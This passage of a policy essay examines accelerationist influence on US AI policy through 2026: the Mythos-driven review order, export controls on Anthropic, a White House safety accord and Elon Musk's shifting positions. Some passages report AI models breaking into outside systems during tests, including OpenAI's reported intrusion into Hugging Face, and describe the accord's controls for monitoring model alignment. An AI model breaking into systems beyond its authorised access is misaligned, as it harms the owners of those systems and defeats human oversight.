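ARI welcomed CAISI as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", in a statement that MacKenzie reproduces in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The agreements, the taskforce and the weapons tests support this view. But ARI wanted the administration to keep the testers, so it had a reason to praise the decision generously.

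The other reading is that safety policy narrowed to national security. Carvao described the change as a move from safety to "secure innovation", and Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported a new focus on the potential of commercial AI. This reading explains more, because almost all the surviving measures protect the country from attackers, while work on fairness lost its official standing. The main exception is the deepfake law, which came from Congress.

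E/acc may not have caused the narrowing. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would no longer work on bias or disinformation, four months before Lutnick made similar changes to the American institute.

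## The Mythos model and the return of federal model review in 2026

On 21 May 2026 Trump was due to sign an order inviting AI companies to show the government their most powerful models before releasing them. He called off the signing that morning, then signed a slightly weaker version twelve days later. His allies had already split over preemption and chip exports, but this dispute is the best available test of accelerationists' influence because it was about AI safety, the subject on which their views are most distinctive.

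### What alarmed officials about Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos is a general-purpose model that proved unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic held back a wide release because it feared attacks on critical infrastructure. The company shared the model with the government and a small group of American technology companies and financial institutions whose software much of the internet depends on.

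The same ability helps defenders. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects classified networks, was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. But a software company has to find a flaw, fix it and get customers to install the fix, while an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. Defenders therefore gain a lot from having such a model first, and officials spent much of 2026 looking for ways to give them early access.

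The White House was controlling access to Mythos before it had a formal system for this. When Anthropic wanted to expand the preview from about 50 companies to 120, officials objected on security grounds. They also worried that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve both those companies and government users, which Anthropic denied. Kahn calls this an "ad hoc licensing process" for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, but officials scrutinised OpenAI's plans for wider access less closely.

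Anthropic was still in court at the time over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. Some officials were removing its models from government while others were trying to get Mythos into more agencies. Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, calls the position "nonsensical".

### The push for review

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the government's response to Mythos. He worked on the order with White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and national cyber director Sean Cairncross. None of the three came from the AI safety movement, and their main concern was hackers.

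Officials disagreed about who should test the models. The Commerce Department wanted to keep testing at CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, which in early May added Google, Microsoft and xAI to the companies giving it early access to their models. Intelligence agencies also wanted the job, and they had a reasonable case because CAISI's experts did not necessarily have the classified information or advanced hacking methods needed to judge a model like Mythos.

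They also disagreed about how much power the testers should have. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a system like the one for medicines, which companies can't sell until the Food and Drug Administration approves them. Wiles rebuked him on social media, writing that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". She wanted the government to see the models early but not to license them.

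Part of Trump's base wanted more oversight of AI models than Wiles did. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists signed a letter that week asking him to test powerful models and approve them before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, then published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters supported testing before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute favours such rules, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but the answers fit Gallup's finding a year earlier.

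### The postponement of 21 May

Officials had spent weeks negotiating the draft and had briefed the leading AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated their support. David Sacks, who had stepped down as AI czar in March, attended official briefings that week and reportedly said he would not oppose the draft. On Thursday 21 May, executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony.

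That day Sacks phoned Trump. According to a Politico story that Kahn cites, Sacks warned that voluntary vetting would work as licensing in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly called Trump with similar concerns, and there was reportedly an attempt to get Vice President Vance's staff to object too. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign in which Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted".

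Trump told reporters that morning that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to hinder America while it was ahead of China.

The accounts of the calls come from unnamed people describing private conversations, so it is uncertain who said what or which caller mattered most. Trump may not have needed much persuading, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that he wasn't keen on the order himself. Still, he had invited chief executives to watch him sign it, which suggests he planned to go ahead, and the timing makes it likely that the callers changed the outcome.

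It's harder to say that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks did so as accelerationists. Musk's xAI and Zuckerberg's Meta both develop advanced models, and a three-month review could cost either company sales. xAI had agreed to early government testing only weeks before, so if Musk did call, he was probably not objecting to testing itself. Sacks, who no longer held the czar's post, had the clearest ideological motive. If he did dismiss the draft as something for "doomers", that is the closest known link between e/acc's vocabulary and a presidential decision, although the word was common by then.

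### The order of 2 June

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the proposal within days. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies told the White House that it couldn't put off an order forever, because their models were only getting more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend. On Monday 1 June, Wiles and Bessent met Trump, with Sacks on the phone. Trump approved a revised version that night, satisfied that the industry would accept it.

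He signed it the next day. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) described the text as "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. The main change cut the time the government would have with a model from up to 90 days to up to 30.

In the order, reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave officials 60 days to design a system that would work as follows:

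1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks to measure how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "trusted partners".
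4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30-day window back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often described it as 30 days before public release. The public might therefore wait much longer than 30 days after the government first sees a model.

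Trump also specified that nothing in this section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The May draft had the same provision and was also voluntary. This complicates the claim by Axios's source that Sacks secured both the shorter window and the voluntary terms, against officials who wanted mandatory testing. Sacks may have won the voluntary terms during earlier drafting, or stopped someone from removing them in the final days, but the postponement seems to have gained him little more than the 60 days.

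The order binds federal agencies but does not require AI developers to do anything, including contact the government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 30 days to issue compulsory security directives to civilian agencies. The Treasury had the same time to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal laws.

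Lawyers at Ropes & Gray thought participation could become hard to refuse, since voluntary schemes that most of an industry joins tend to become the standard others use to judge a company. They also pointed out that because the benchmarks are secret, a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies, and the public can't comment on the criteria as it could on an ordinary regulation. Sacks had made a similar argument to Trump, that voluntary review could become licensing in practice.

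Platformer called pre-release review a revival of a Biden-era idea, but the two presidents' policies differ. Biden required developers of the largest models to report on their training and the results of their safety tests. Trump made participation voluntary and invited developers to give the model itself to an intelligence agency. His review covers only hacking ability, whereas Biden's reports also covered biological weapons and other dangers. Neither president gave officials the power to stop a release.

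### Who won

Analysts reached opposite conclusions about the signed order. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, titled its analysis *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*. The law firm Arnold & Porter wrote in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) that Trump had made some concessions but kept the core of the plan, including the classified review.

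They were using different baselines. Bannon's letter had asked for compulsory testing and approval, and Hassett had suggested something similar, so by that standard the accelerationists won easily. But in January 2025 Trump had revoked a rule that only required companies to report on their models, and sixteen months later he was asking companies to let the NSA examine them. Sacks had opposed the review but could only delay and shorten it. Comparing the review with the January 2025 policy is the better measure of his influence, because he helped to create that policy.

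Supporters of regulation were also disappointed. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, called it an important step but said the government must be able to block dangerous releases, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order a win for the "military-industrial complex" and its "voluntarism" a fiction. He feared that officials would use its open-ended powers to influence what AI systems may say.

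### Export controls on Anthropic

Within weeks, the Commerce Department imposed something much closer to a licence. After Amazon told Bessent about safety problems at Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter placing export controls on the company. The confrontation ended when Anthropic took down its Mythos and Fable models. Axios wrote that Lutnick had in effect created a licensing regime that could later reach other AI companies.

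Trump's ban on licensing did not prevent this because it covers only the order's section on model review, and Lutnick was using export law. Export controls normally restrict what a company may send abroad or share with foreigners. But Anthropic supplies its models over the internet, and a company that can't reliably separate foreign users from American ones may have to stop serving both. That would explain why a restriction on exports led to a takedown.

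This was a far heavier burden on a developer than the voluntary review that Sacks had fought, and it was the only federal measure of 2026 on model releases that clearly bound an AI company. But it is weak evidence that the administration had accepted the case for AI safety, because the company was Anthropic, which Trump and Hegseth had been trying to drive out of government work since February. Officials might have been less willing to treat another developer this way. A senior official praised Lutnick for "fixing a problem", and at the G7 summit soon afterwards Lutnick led talks on expanding access to advanced models.

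Anthropic was able to continue both lines. In November it introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

### The unpublished framework

Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues' (2026) analysis of the order for the law firm Latham & Watkins. They more or less met the deadline. Goryachev (2026) reported in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that the White House went through the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August.

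But the White House did not publish the framework. On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release it, in a letter posted by ARI (2026). They accepted that he might need to keep some details secret, but argued that the public should know the standards and procedures by which the government gets first access to such powerful technology. They also wrote that Congress couldn't sensibly turn the framework into law without seeing it.

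The signatories included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left, and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. Americans for Prosperity's position was consistent with its stance in 2023, when it demanded the records behind Biden's AI order.

The groups also complained that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and could lead to regulatory capture. Andreessen and Sacks had made the same accusation against Biden's officials and then against Anthropic. The accusation fits this framework better than it fit Biden's order, because the order was public.

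### The White House accord of 29 September

By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, which added to existing concerns about what human hackers might do with a model. Amodei wanted slower development so that companies could evaluate new models properly, and Altman and Musk supported him. Trump called the warnings a hoax and announced an "AI Force" on 19 September. Ten days later he brought the industry's leaders to the White House to sign a short agreement.

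Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence himself, together with leaders of six companies: Nvidia (Jensen Huang), xAI (Musk), OpenAI (its president, Greg Brockman), Meta (Zuckerberg), Anthropic (Amodei) and Google (Sundar Pichai). ("Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.) The companies promised four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes:

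- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and its alignment (whether it does what its developer intends) during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

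The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards and accepted that it "may make sense" to write the commitments into law later.

The first commitment is the most striking because it treats models breaking into systems on their own as a practical problem. Officials had designed the June order around human attackers, and the 2025 Action Plan had not listed loss of control among the dangers to test for. Trump signed the document two weeks after saying that robots would not be taking over. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the commitment's wording to the incidents the companies had disclosed.

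The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Each company picks its own auditor, and no official can penalise a company for skipping the audit, but Illinois will require annual independent audits by law from 2028. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes bring a deceptive business practices case against a company that breaks a public promise, but it would have to choose to do so, and its chairman works for a president who wants companies to police themselves.

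Self-policing also depends on executives listening to their staff. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee could help if its members learn of such warnings.

Amodei called the accord "a start". Sacks wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and treated the matter as settled. The accord suited Sacks better, since Amodei had asked for measures to slow development and it contains none. But Sacks, who had spent years arguing that fear of AI was mostly manufactured, was now praising companies for promising outside audits of their models' alignment. Accelerationists still had a great deal of influence over the form of the policy, but rather less over whether the government took the danger seriously.

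### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October the "AI Force" became the Super Intelligence Force, with Jay Clayton in charge. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) lists Vance, Bessent and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth among its members, besides its three vice-chairs. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, George W. Bush's secretary of state, advise it from outside government. Fortune reported that Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. Religious groups are an unusual choice for a technology panel to consult, but many conservative Christians distrust AI, and the midterm elections were a month away.

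The charter directs members to plan for AI-enabled threats to society "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture that would stifle innovation and competition". "Regulatory capture" had been Sacks's and Andreessen's main charge against companies that want AI rules, so its use in the charter is better evidence of their influence than another mention of "innovation" would be. The phrase suggests influence from the investors rather than from e/acc's founders.

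Clayton's first task is a report on the technology's risks and opportunities and on how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches. It is due within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027 if he counts from the announcement. Recommendations will follow on how agencies could respond better with their existing powers. The Force can advise and coordinate, but its announced duties would not let it require a test or hold back a model.

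In early December the report was not due for almost two months, and two of the officials who had revived the June order, Wiles and Cairncross, had left or were leaving their posts. *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026), a RealClearPolitics essay by Frances Townsend, who advised George W. Bush on homeland security, still discussed what the Force might achieve. If Clayton takes until the deadline, his report will reach a Congress that Democrats control.

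## Elon Musk between extinction warnings and deregulation

Elon Musk signed the September 2026 accord for xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023. He had been warning for twelve years that AI could destroy humanity. He was also the largest donor in the 2024 election. Donald Trump, whom he helped elect, revoked the main federal reporting rule for frontier models on his first day in office.

### From the first warnings to SB 1047

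Musk told an audience at MIT in 2014 that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). He wanted national or international oversight. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for safety research, and that December he helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit counterweight to Google. He has said that Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of machines. In 2017 he told American governors that AI was a rare case where regulators should act before the harm appeared.

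Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. According to an account OpenAI later published, he had asked for majority ownership and the job of chief executive, and then proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla.

In March 2023 Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. He had incorporated xAI about two weeks earlier. By July, according to *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023), he and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build a superintelligence that wouldn't do so.

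Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024, days after the Republicans adopted a draft platform promising to repeal Biden's AI order. Six weeks later he called SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, a "tough call" but said the state should probably pass it. OpenAI, Meta and a16z opposed the bill. It would also have applied to xAI once the company trained a large enough model.

### His estimates of the risk

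At a conference in Riyadh in October 2024, Musk put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) noted that he was raising billions of dollars for xAI at the time. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him in 2025 how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity, he said it was "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" within five to ten years, according to The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us*. That July he said AI would most likely be good for mankind, but that he would want to be around to see it even if it weren't (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

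Musk gave his fullest recent account of his views on AI in a July 2026 interview with the editor of The Economist, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He predicts that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that humans will no longer be in control in ten. When she asked whether he still put the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20%, he said only that the risk wasn't zero, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese transcript. She then asked if he would board a rocket with those odds of exploding, and he said yes. But unlike a rocket passenger, most of the people AI might kill have not chosen to take the risk.

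In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* still listed Musk's estimate at around 20%, beside Amodei's 10% to 25%. It also quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, as saying that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess". Musk gave no new figure that autumn. In October he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that the danger remained, according to Huxiu's Chinese version of the interview. In December RT reported that he had named AI, natural disaster and world war as possible causes of human extinction in a magazine interview.

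Musk's estimate of the risk has barely changed since 2024, but his view of what people should do about it has changed a great deal. In 2023 he asked the whole industry to stop for six months. In the July 2026 interview he said he sometimes thought people shouldn't press a stop button even if they had one, because great benefits were the most likely result. He added that he couldn't stop AI anyway, so he could either be sad about it or join in. He also conceded that founding OpenAI had unintentionally sped up AI.

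### Campaign money and the Department of Government Efficiency

Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly through his own America PAC. Its best-known activity was a petition supporting free speech and gun rights, with a $1 million prize each day for someone who had signed. The PAC's campaign did not focus on AI.

Some safety campaigners saw an opportunity in Musk's closeness to Trump. In November 2024, ARI sought 10,000 signatures for a petition to give Musk a role in Trump's AI policy. It argued that "proper mechanisms" could deal with his conflicts of interest, according to techyes.pages.dev's *Elon musk donald trump ai policy* (2024).

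Trump put him in charge of cutting government instead. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump created on the day he revoked Biden's AI order, was a White House team that pushed agencies to dismiss staff and cancel contracts. It had no special policy on AI, but its cuts reached several agencies that worked on it:

- The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic AI research, dismissed 168 people in February 2025 and later took back about half.
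- NIST, the parent of the AI Safety Institute, dismissed more than 70 recent hires.
- The federal road safety agency lost specialists in automated driving while it was investigating Tesla's driver-assistance software.

Biden's officials had recruited more than 200 AI specialists by mid-2024, and many were still on probation when DOGE cut staff. DOGE targeted recent hires across the government, so these cuts don't show that Musk wanted less AI safety work. But he had more power over federal staffing than any other AI executive has had, and there is no public record of him using it to protect the government's AI testers.

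In October 2026, Musk said DOGE had proved there was "no way we were gonna solve the deficit from within the government" (Allen, 2026, *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*). He also admitted that he had got carried away with DOGE, according to Stan (2026, *Musk tells Isaacson only AI and robots can fix US debt*). If only AI and robots can fix the public finances, as he now argues, slowing AI also has a fiscal cost.

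Musk left the government at the end of May 2025 and within days called Trump's budget bill a "disgusting abomination". Trump threatened to cancel his companies' federal contracts. The bill still contained the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Musk had supported SB 1047, but he campaigned against the budget bill because of debt, not the moratorium. He announced a new political party in July and soon dropped the idea. That November he returned to the White House for a dinner with the Saudi crown prince.

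### Whether he pressed for safety rules

In April 2025, as Musk was preparing to leave, Hausenloy suggested that Musk might have been one of the more moderating influences on Trump regarding AI. Hausenloy based this on Musk's risk estimates and did not identify any decision that Musk had changed.

In May 2026, Trump called off the signing of his executive order on model review. Semafor reported that Musk and others had stopped it by appealing to accelerationists on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk denied this. "I still don't know what was in that executive order," he wrote, adding that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) places their conversation between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which is compatible with Musk's denial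 if Trump had already decided not to sign. Musk's account is also unflattering, because it means he had not found out what was in the most important federal safety measure then under discussion.

Two months later, Musk proposed that leading AI companies talk every few weeks and give one another a week or two to review each new model before release. If a rival found a danger and the developer ignored it, the government would step in. Musk doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge a model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). He would include Chinese laboratories and have reviewers warn both Washington and Beijing, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*.

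The scheme relies on competitors to report flaws out of self-interest, but they have just as much reason to exaggerate them, and a company that is behind would get an early look at better models. Musk's company also wasn't in the Frontier Model Forum, where Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others already share information about threats.

Musk recorded his "enjoy the ride" interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) contrasts his relaxed tone with that news. By September he sounded more worried. When Amodei called for slower development, Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Two days later, Trump called the fears a conspiracy. In *Dario Is Right*, a newsletter essay published that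 week, Grech (2026) complained that neither Musk nor Altman had since defended the slowdown. At the *All-In* summit, Musk answered questions about AI's dangers by joking that we are all going to die anyway, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes an accord that includes regular meetings between companies, which Musk had asked for in July. Under the accord, outside auditors will check the models, not rivals. Musk has argued in public for some oversight, but there is no known evidence that he has asked Trump for a binding rule.

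### xAI's record and Musk's lawsuits

Musk merged xAI with his social network X in March 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026. SpaceX depends heavily on government contracts, which gives him a reason to avoid another fight with Trump.

xAI's chatbot, Grok, has had some of the worst public failures of any major model. In July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", after xAI had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The company launched Grok 4 the next day without the safety report that rivals normally publish, and released one in August. Around the new year, users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and of children, and regulators in several countries opened investigations before xAI restricted the feature. The Pentagon announced in the same weeks that it would bring Grok onto its networks.

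The Future of Life Institute, which Musk had helped fund, gave xAI a D for safety in both July and December 2025. The company was three months late with the final version of its safety framework. All eleven of Musk's original co-founders had left xAI by May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), which also reported persistent criticism that Grok lagged behind its competitors.

In court, Musk has mostly fought OpenAI. He sued in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission, and in February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit that controlled it. A jury rejected his $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In June a judge dismissed xAI's separate trade secrets suit, ruling that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced one of its engineers to steal them (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk’s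 xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). She had already dismissed the suit once, and OpenAI then asked for $1 million in legal fees (Stanciuc, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, 2026). A third suit alleged that Apple and OpenAI had shut out competitors. Apple settled, on terms that the judge would not let OpenAI see (AppleInsider, *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI*, 2026).

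xAI has also sued states, including Colorado over its discrimination law and California over a law that makes developers describe their training data.

### Three explanations

Musk says that AI is coming regardless and that he can make it safer by building it. If that is his reason, his warnings shouldn't depend on his business interests, he should accept rules that bind his own company, and xAI should be more careful than its rivals. The first two hold up fairly well, but the third doesn't. He was warning about AI nine years before he founded xAI, and he backed SB 1047 while running the company.

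Musk's theory of safety may account for part of the gap. He told Isaacson that an AI needs to be truth-seeking and curious about the universe, and that forcing it to believe contradictory things could drive it mad, like the computer HAL in *2001*. A developer who believed this would worry more about political filters than about safety reports. But the theory doesn't excuse sexual images of children. It also isn't very reassuring on its own terms, because Musk expects a superintelligence to watch over humans as we watch chimpanzees in a nature reserve, and people have also experimented on chimpanzees and cut down their forests.

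If commercial rivalry drives Musk's positions, he would want restraint when someone else is ahead and resist rules that cost xAI money. That fits the timing of the pause letter, the lawsuits and the bid for OpenAI. It also fits a review scheme that would show a lagging company its rivals' unreleased models. Rivalry hardly explains his 2014 warnings, and his support for SB 1047 is also hard to explain this way, although a rule that slowed the leaders could have helped xAI on balance. Rivalry alone also makes it hard to explain why he told The Economist that Anthropic now led the field and that everyone he had met there seemed well-intentioned.

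Musk may dislike most regulation but make an exception for AI. If so, he would cut government in general but spare the people who test AI, and support rules against catastrophe while opposing rules about bias. This explanation is consistent with his 2017 speech to the governors and with xAI's decision in July 2025 to sign only the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code for AI developers, calling other parts harmful to innovation. It is harder to reconcile with DOGE, which made no exception for AI, and with his silence when Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule. The exception had become much smaller by 2026, when he wanted competitors to do the reviewing and the government to act only as a last resort.

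Rivalry explains most of what Musk has done since 2023. His fear of AI still looks real, because he voiced it for years before he founded xAI. But he seems to have stopped believing that anyone can act on it, which leaves him free to compete.

### How far he belongs with e/acc

Metcalf counts Musk among the accelerationists, while Hausenloy left him out of that faction and thought he might be restraining Trump. Each description fits part of his record. Like Verdon, Musk wants civilisation to use far more energy and spread beyond Earth. He is also plainly an ally of the accelerationists in politics and business, since Andreessen helped to recruit people for DOGE and Andreessen's firm has invested in X and xAI.

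On AI risk, Musk has been closer to the people e/acc was founded to mock. Andreessen's manifesto calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. By that reasoning, the AI pause Musk had called for in an open letter seven months earlier would have let people die. Andreessen's firm campaigned against SB 1047, while Musk supported it. Musk also says he founded OpenAI to oppose roughly the same attitude as Verdon's post-humanism.

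Musk has no well-documented claim to the e/acc label, so he is at most e/acc-adjacent, though his recent fatalism brings him closer to the movement. In the July interview he dismissed the question about extinction by saying that the universe will end in heat death anyway and that everything before then is part of the ride. Verdon starts from the same physics and concludes that civilisation should grow as fast as it can. Musk takes only consolation from it, and two months later he agreed with Amodei that AI should slow down.

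## Arguments over whether accelerationists drove the shift

Metcalf counts Musk as an accelerationist and Hausenloy doesn't, partly because they disagree about what drives the administration. Metcalf thinks it is a shared ideology, while Hausenloy sees rival factions. Other writers think the main driver is national power or money. Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media argues that accelerationists helped elect a president who slowed technology down. Metcalf and Hausenloy both wrote in the first half of 2025, so their accounts can be checked against later events.

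### Accelerationism as the governing ideology

In June 2025 Metcalf argued that accelerationism is a strategy, which people with incompatible goals can share. He used this to explain why a president who has reportedly never used a computer had allied himself with technologists who hope machines will replace human judgement. Metcalf thinks that Nick Land, whose vision of the future is bleak, and Andreessen, whose vision is optimistic, both want technology to remove the politics that block them. He quotes Peter Thiel, who said in 2010 that technology could change the world without anyone "having to constantly convince people". On this reading, Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, put AI into government because controlling the systems gives control over the decisions.

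This account connects AI policy to the attack on the civil service. Vittoria Elliott of Wired gave supporting evidence on a Data & Society panel in January 2026. She said DOGE had used its access to computer systems to cut off money at USAID, the foreign aid agency, although only Congress could legally close it. But she also said that Russell Vought, the budget director and a longtime conservative official, and Curtis Yarvin both wanted to dismantle the administrative state. Vought could have wanted the same cuts without any theory about AI.

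Metcalf's definition also makes his conclusion too easy to reach. If accelerationism means hastening the collapse of institutions, any president who dismantles agencies quickly will look like an accelerationist. His account is less helpful for explaining cases where the technologists lost, as they did in Congress over state AI laws.

Academic work on Musk supports a narrower claim. Ranger and Ranger describe a "Muskian futurism" that combines futurism, cyber-libertarianism, neo-reaction, white supremacism and self-interest. They call it a dangerous technocratic accelerationism, but they distinguish it from nationalism and say it exists alongside other groups with similar influence over the administration. Their account is closer to Hausenloy's view than to Metcalf's.

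### Factions and interests

Hausenloy described the populist right as a faction alongside the accelerationists and China hawks, and divided it into religious traditionalists who see building "machine gods" as potential heresy and worker advocates who remember what globalisation did to factory towns. He predicted that once the security risks became obvious, accelerationists would ask for guardrails, but only superficial ones, and populists would grow more comfortable with government intervention. Events in 2026 were consistent with both predictions, as Sacks praised a voluntary safety accord and Bannon signed a letter asking for compulsory testing.

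Bannon's side saw the quarrel in much the same way. SpaceDaily quoted him as warning, "The tech bros are out of control." Sacks dismissed such criticism as a red herring from "doomers" who want all progress to stop, but that description poorly fits a populist worried about jobs.

Hausenloy's map of factions is less suited to officials whose influence depends on their standing with Trump. Howard Lutnick promoted chip sales to China in 2025 and imposed export controls on Anthropic a year later, so he does not stay in one faction for long. Axios reported that he had been out of favour for going off message in television interviews, and that the confrontation with Anthropic returned him to favour.

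The best evidence that accelerationists were the strongest faction concerns Andreessen's firm, a16z. When senior White House and congressional aides consider moves affecting AI companies, they regularly call the firm's chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, before anyone else outside government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). A firm that hears of a proposal early can object before officials commit to it, so some of its victories may leave no public record. But this is ordinary lobbying, and aides can take McCune's advice without having heard of e/acc.

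Edward Ongweso Jr., a technology critic on the same panel as Elliott, thinks material interests hold the coalition together. He describes a "Silicon Valley Consensus" in which cloud companies, venture capitalists, fossil fuel firms and the government all gain from building as much AI infrastructure as possible. He thinks many of them care less about what AI can do than about cashing out in time or securing an early lead. White makes a related argument in *The year of technoligarchy* that Trump brought technology executives into power so they could dismantle regulators and write their own rules.

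The theory that commercial interests drove the shift explains why people with no common philosophy cooperate, and why Nvidia and a16z could want the same thing. But it is hard to refute, because some company gains from almost any policy. It also can't by itself explain the decisions that cost the industry money.

### National primacy

A third group of writers thinks the administration cared most about American power. Truthdig's national security argument is one version, and The Nation (2025) describes a president who insisted on winning the race whatever the risks or costs. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) argues that the contest with China explains why the federal government had so little interest in regulating AI. It quotes Sacks defining victory as "the whole world" consolidating around American technology.

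This view explains export promotion and the restrictions on remote access to chips, which neither e/acc nor the industry's profits would predict. But as Axios itself notes, Biden shared the belief about China, yet he kept a reporting rule that Trump revoked. Sacks's definition of winning is also flexible enough for an official to call a sale to China a step towards victory, which means that somebody else's preferences have to determine what counts as winning.

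The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) doubts that a single idea governed the policy, and blames contradictory impulses, weakened agencies and susceptibility to outside interests. This explanation fits the postponed review order well, but it fits Trump's opposition to state AI laws less well because he kept that up for more than a year.

### Tariffs, research and energy

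Maiberg argues in 404 Media that the accelerationists wanted speed but got a "decel president". According to a summary by the news aggregator Techmeme, he cites a brain drain and tariffs that hurt technology companies.

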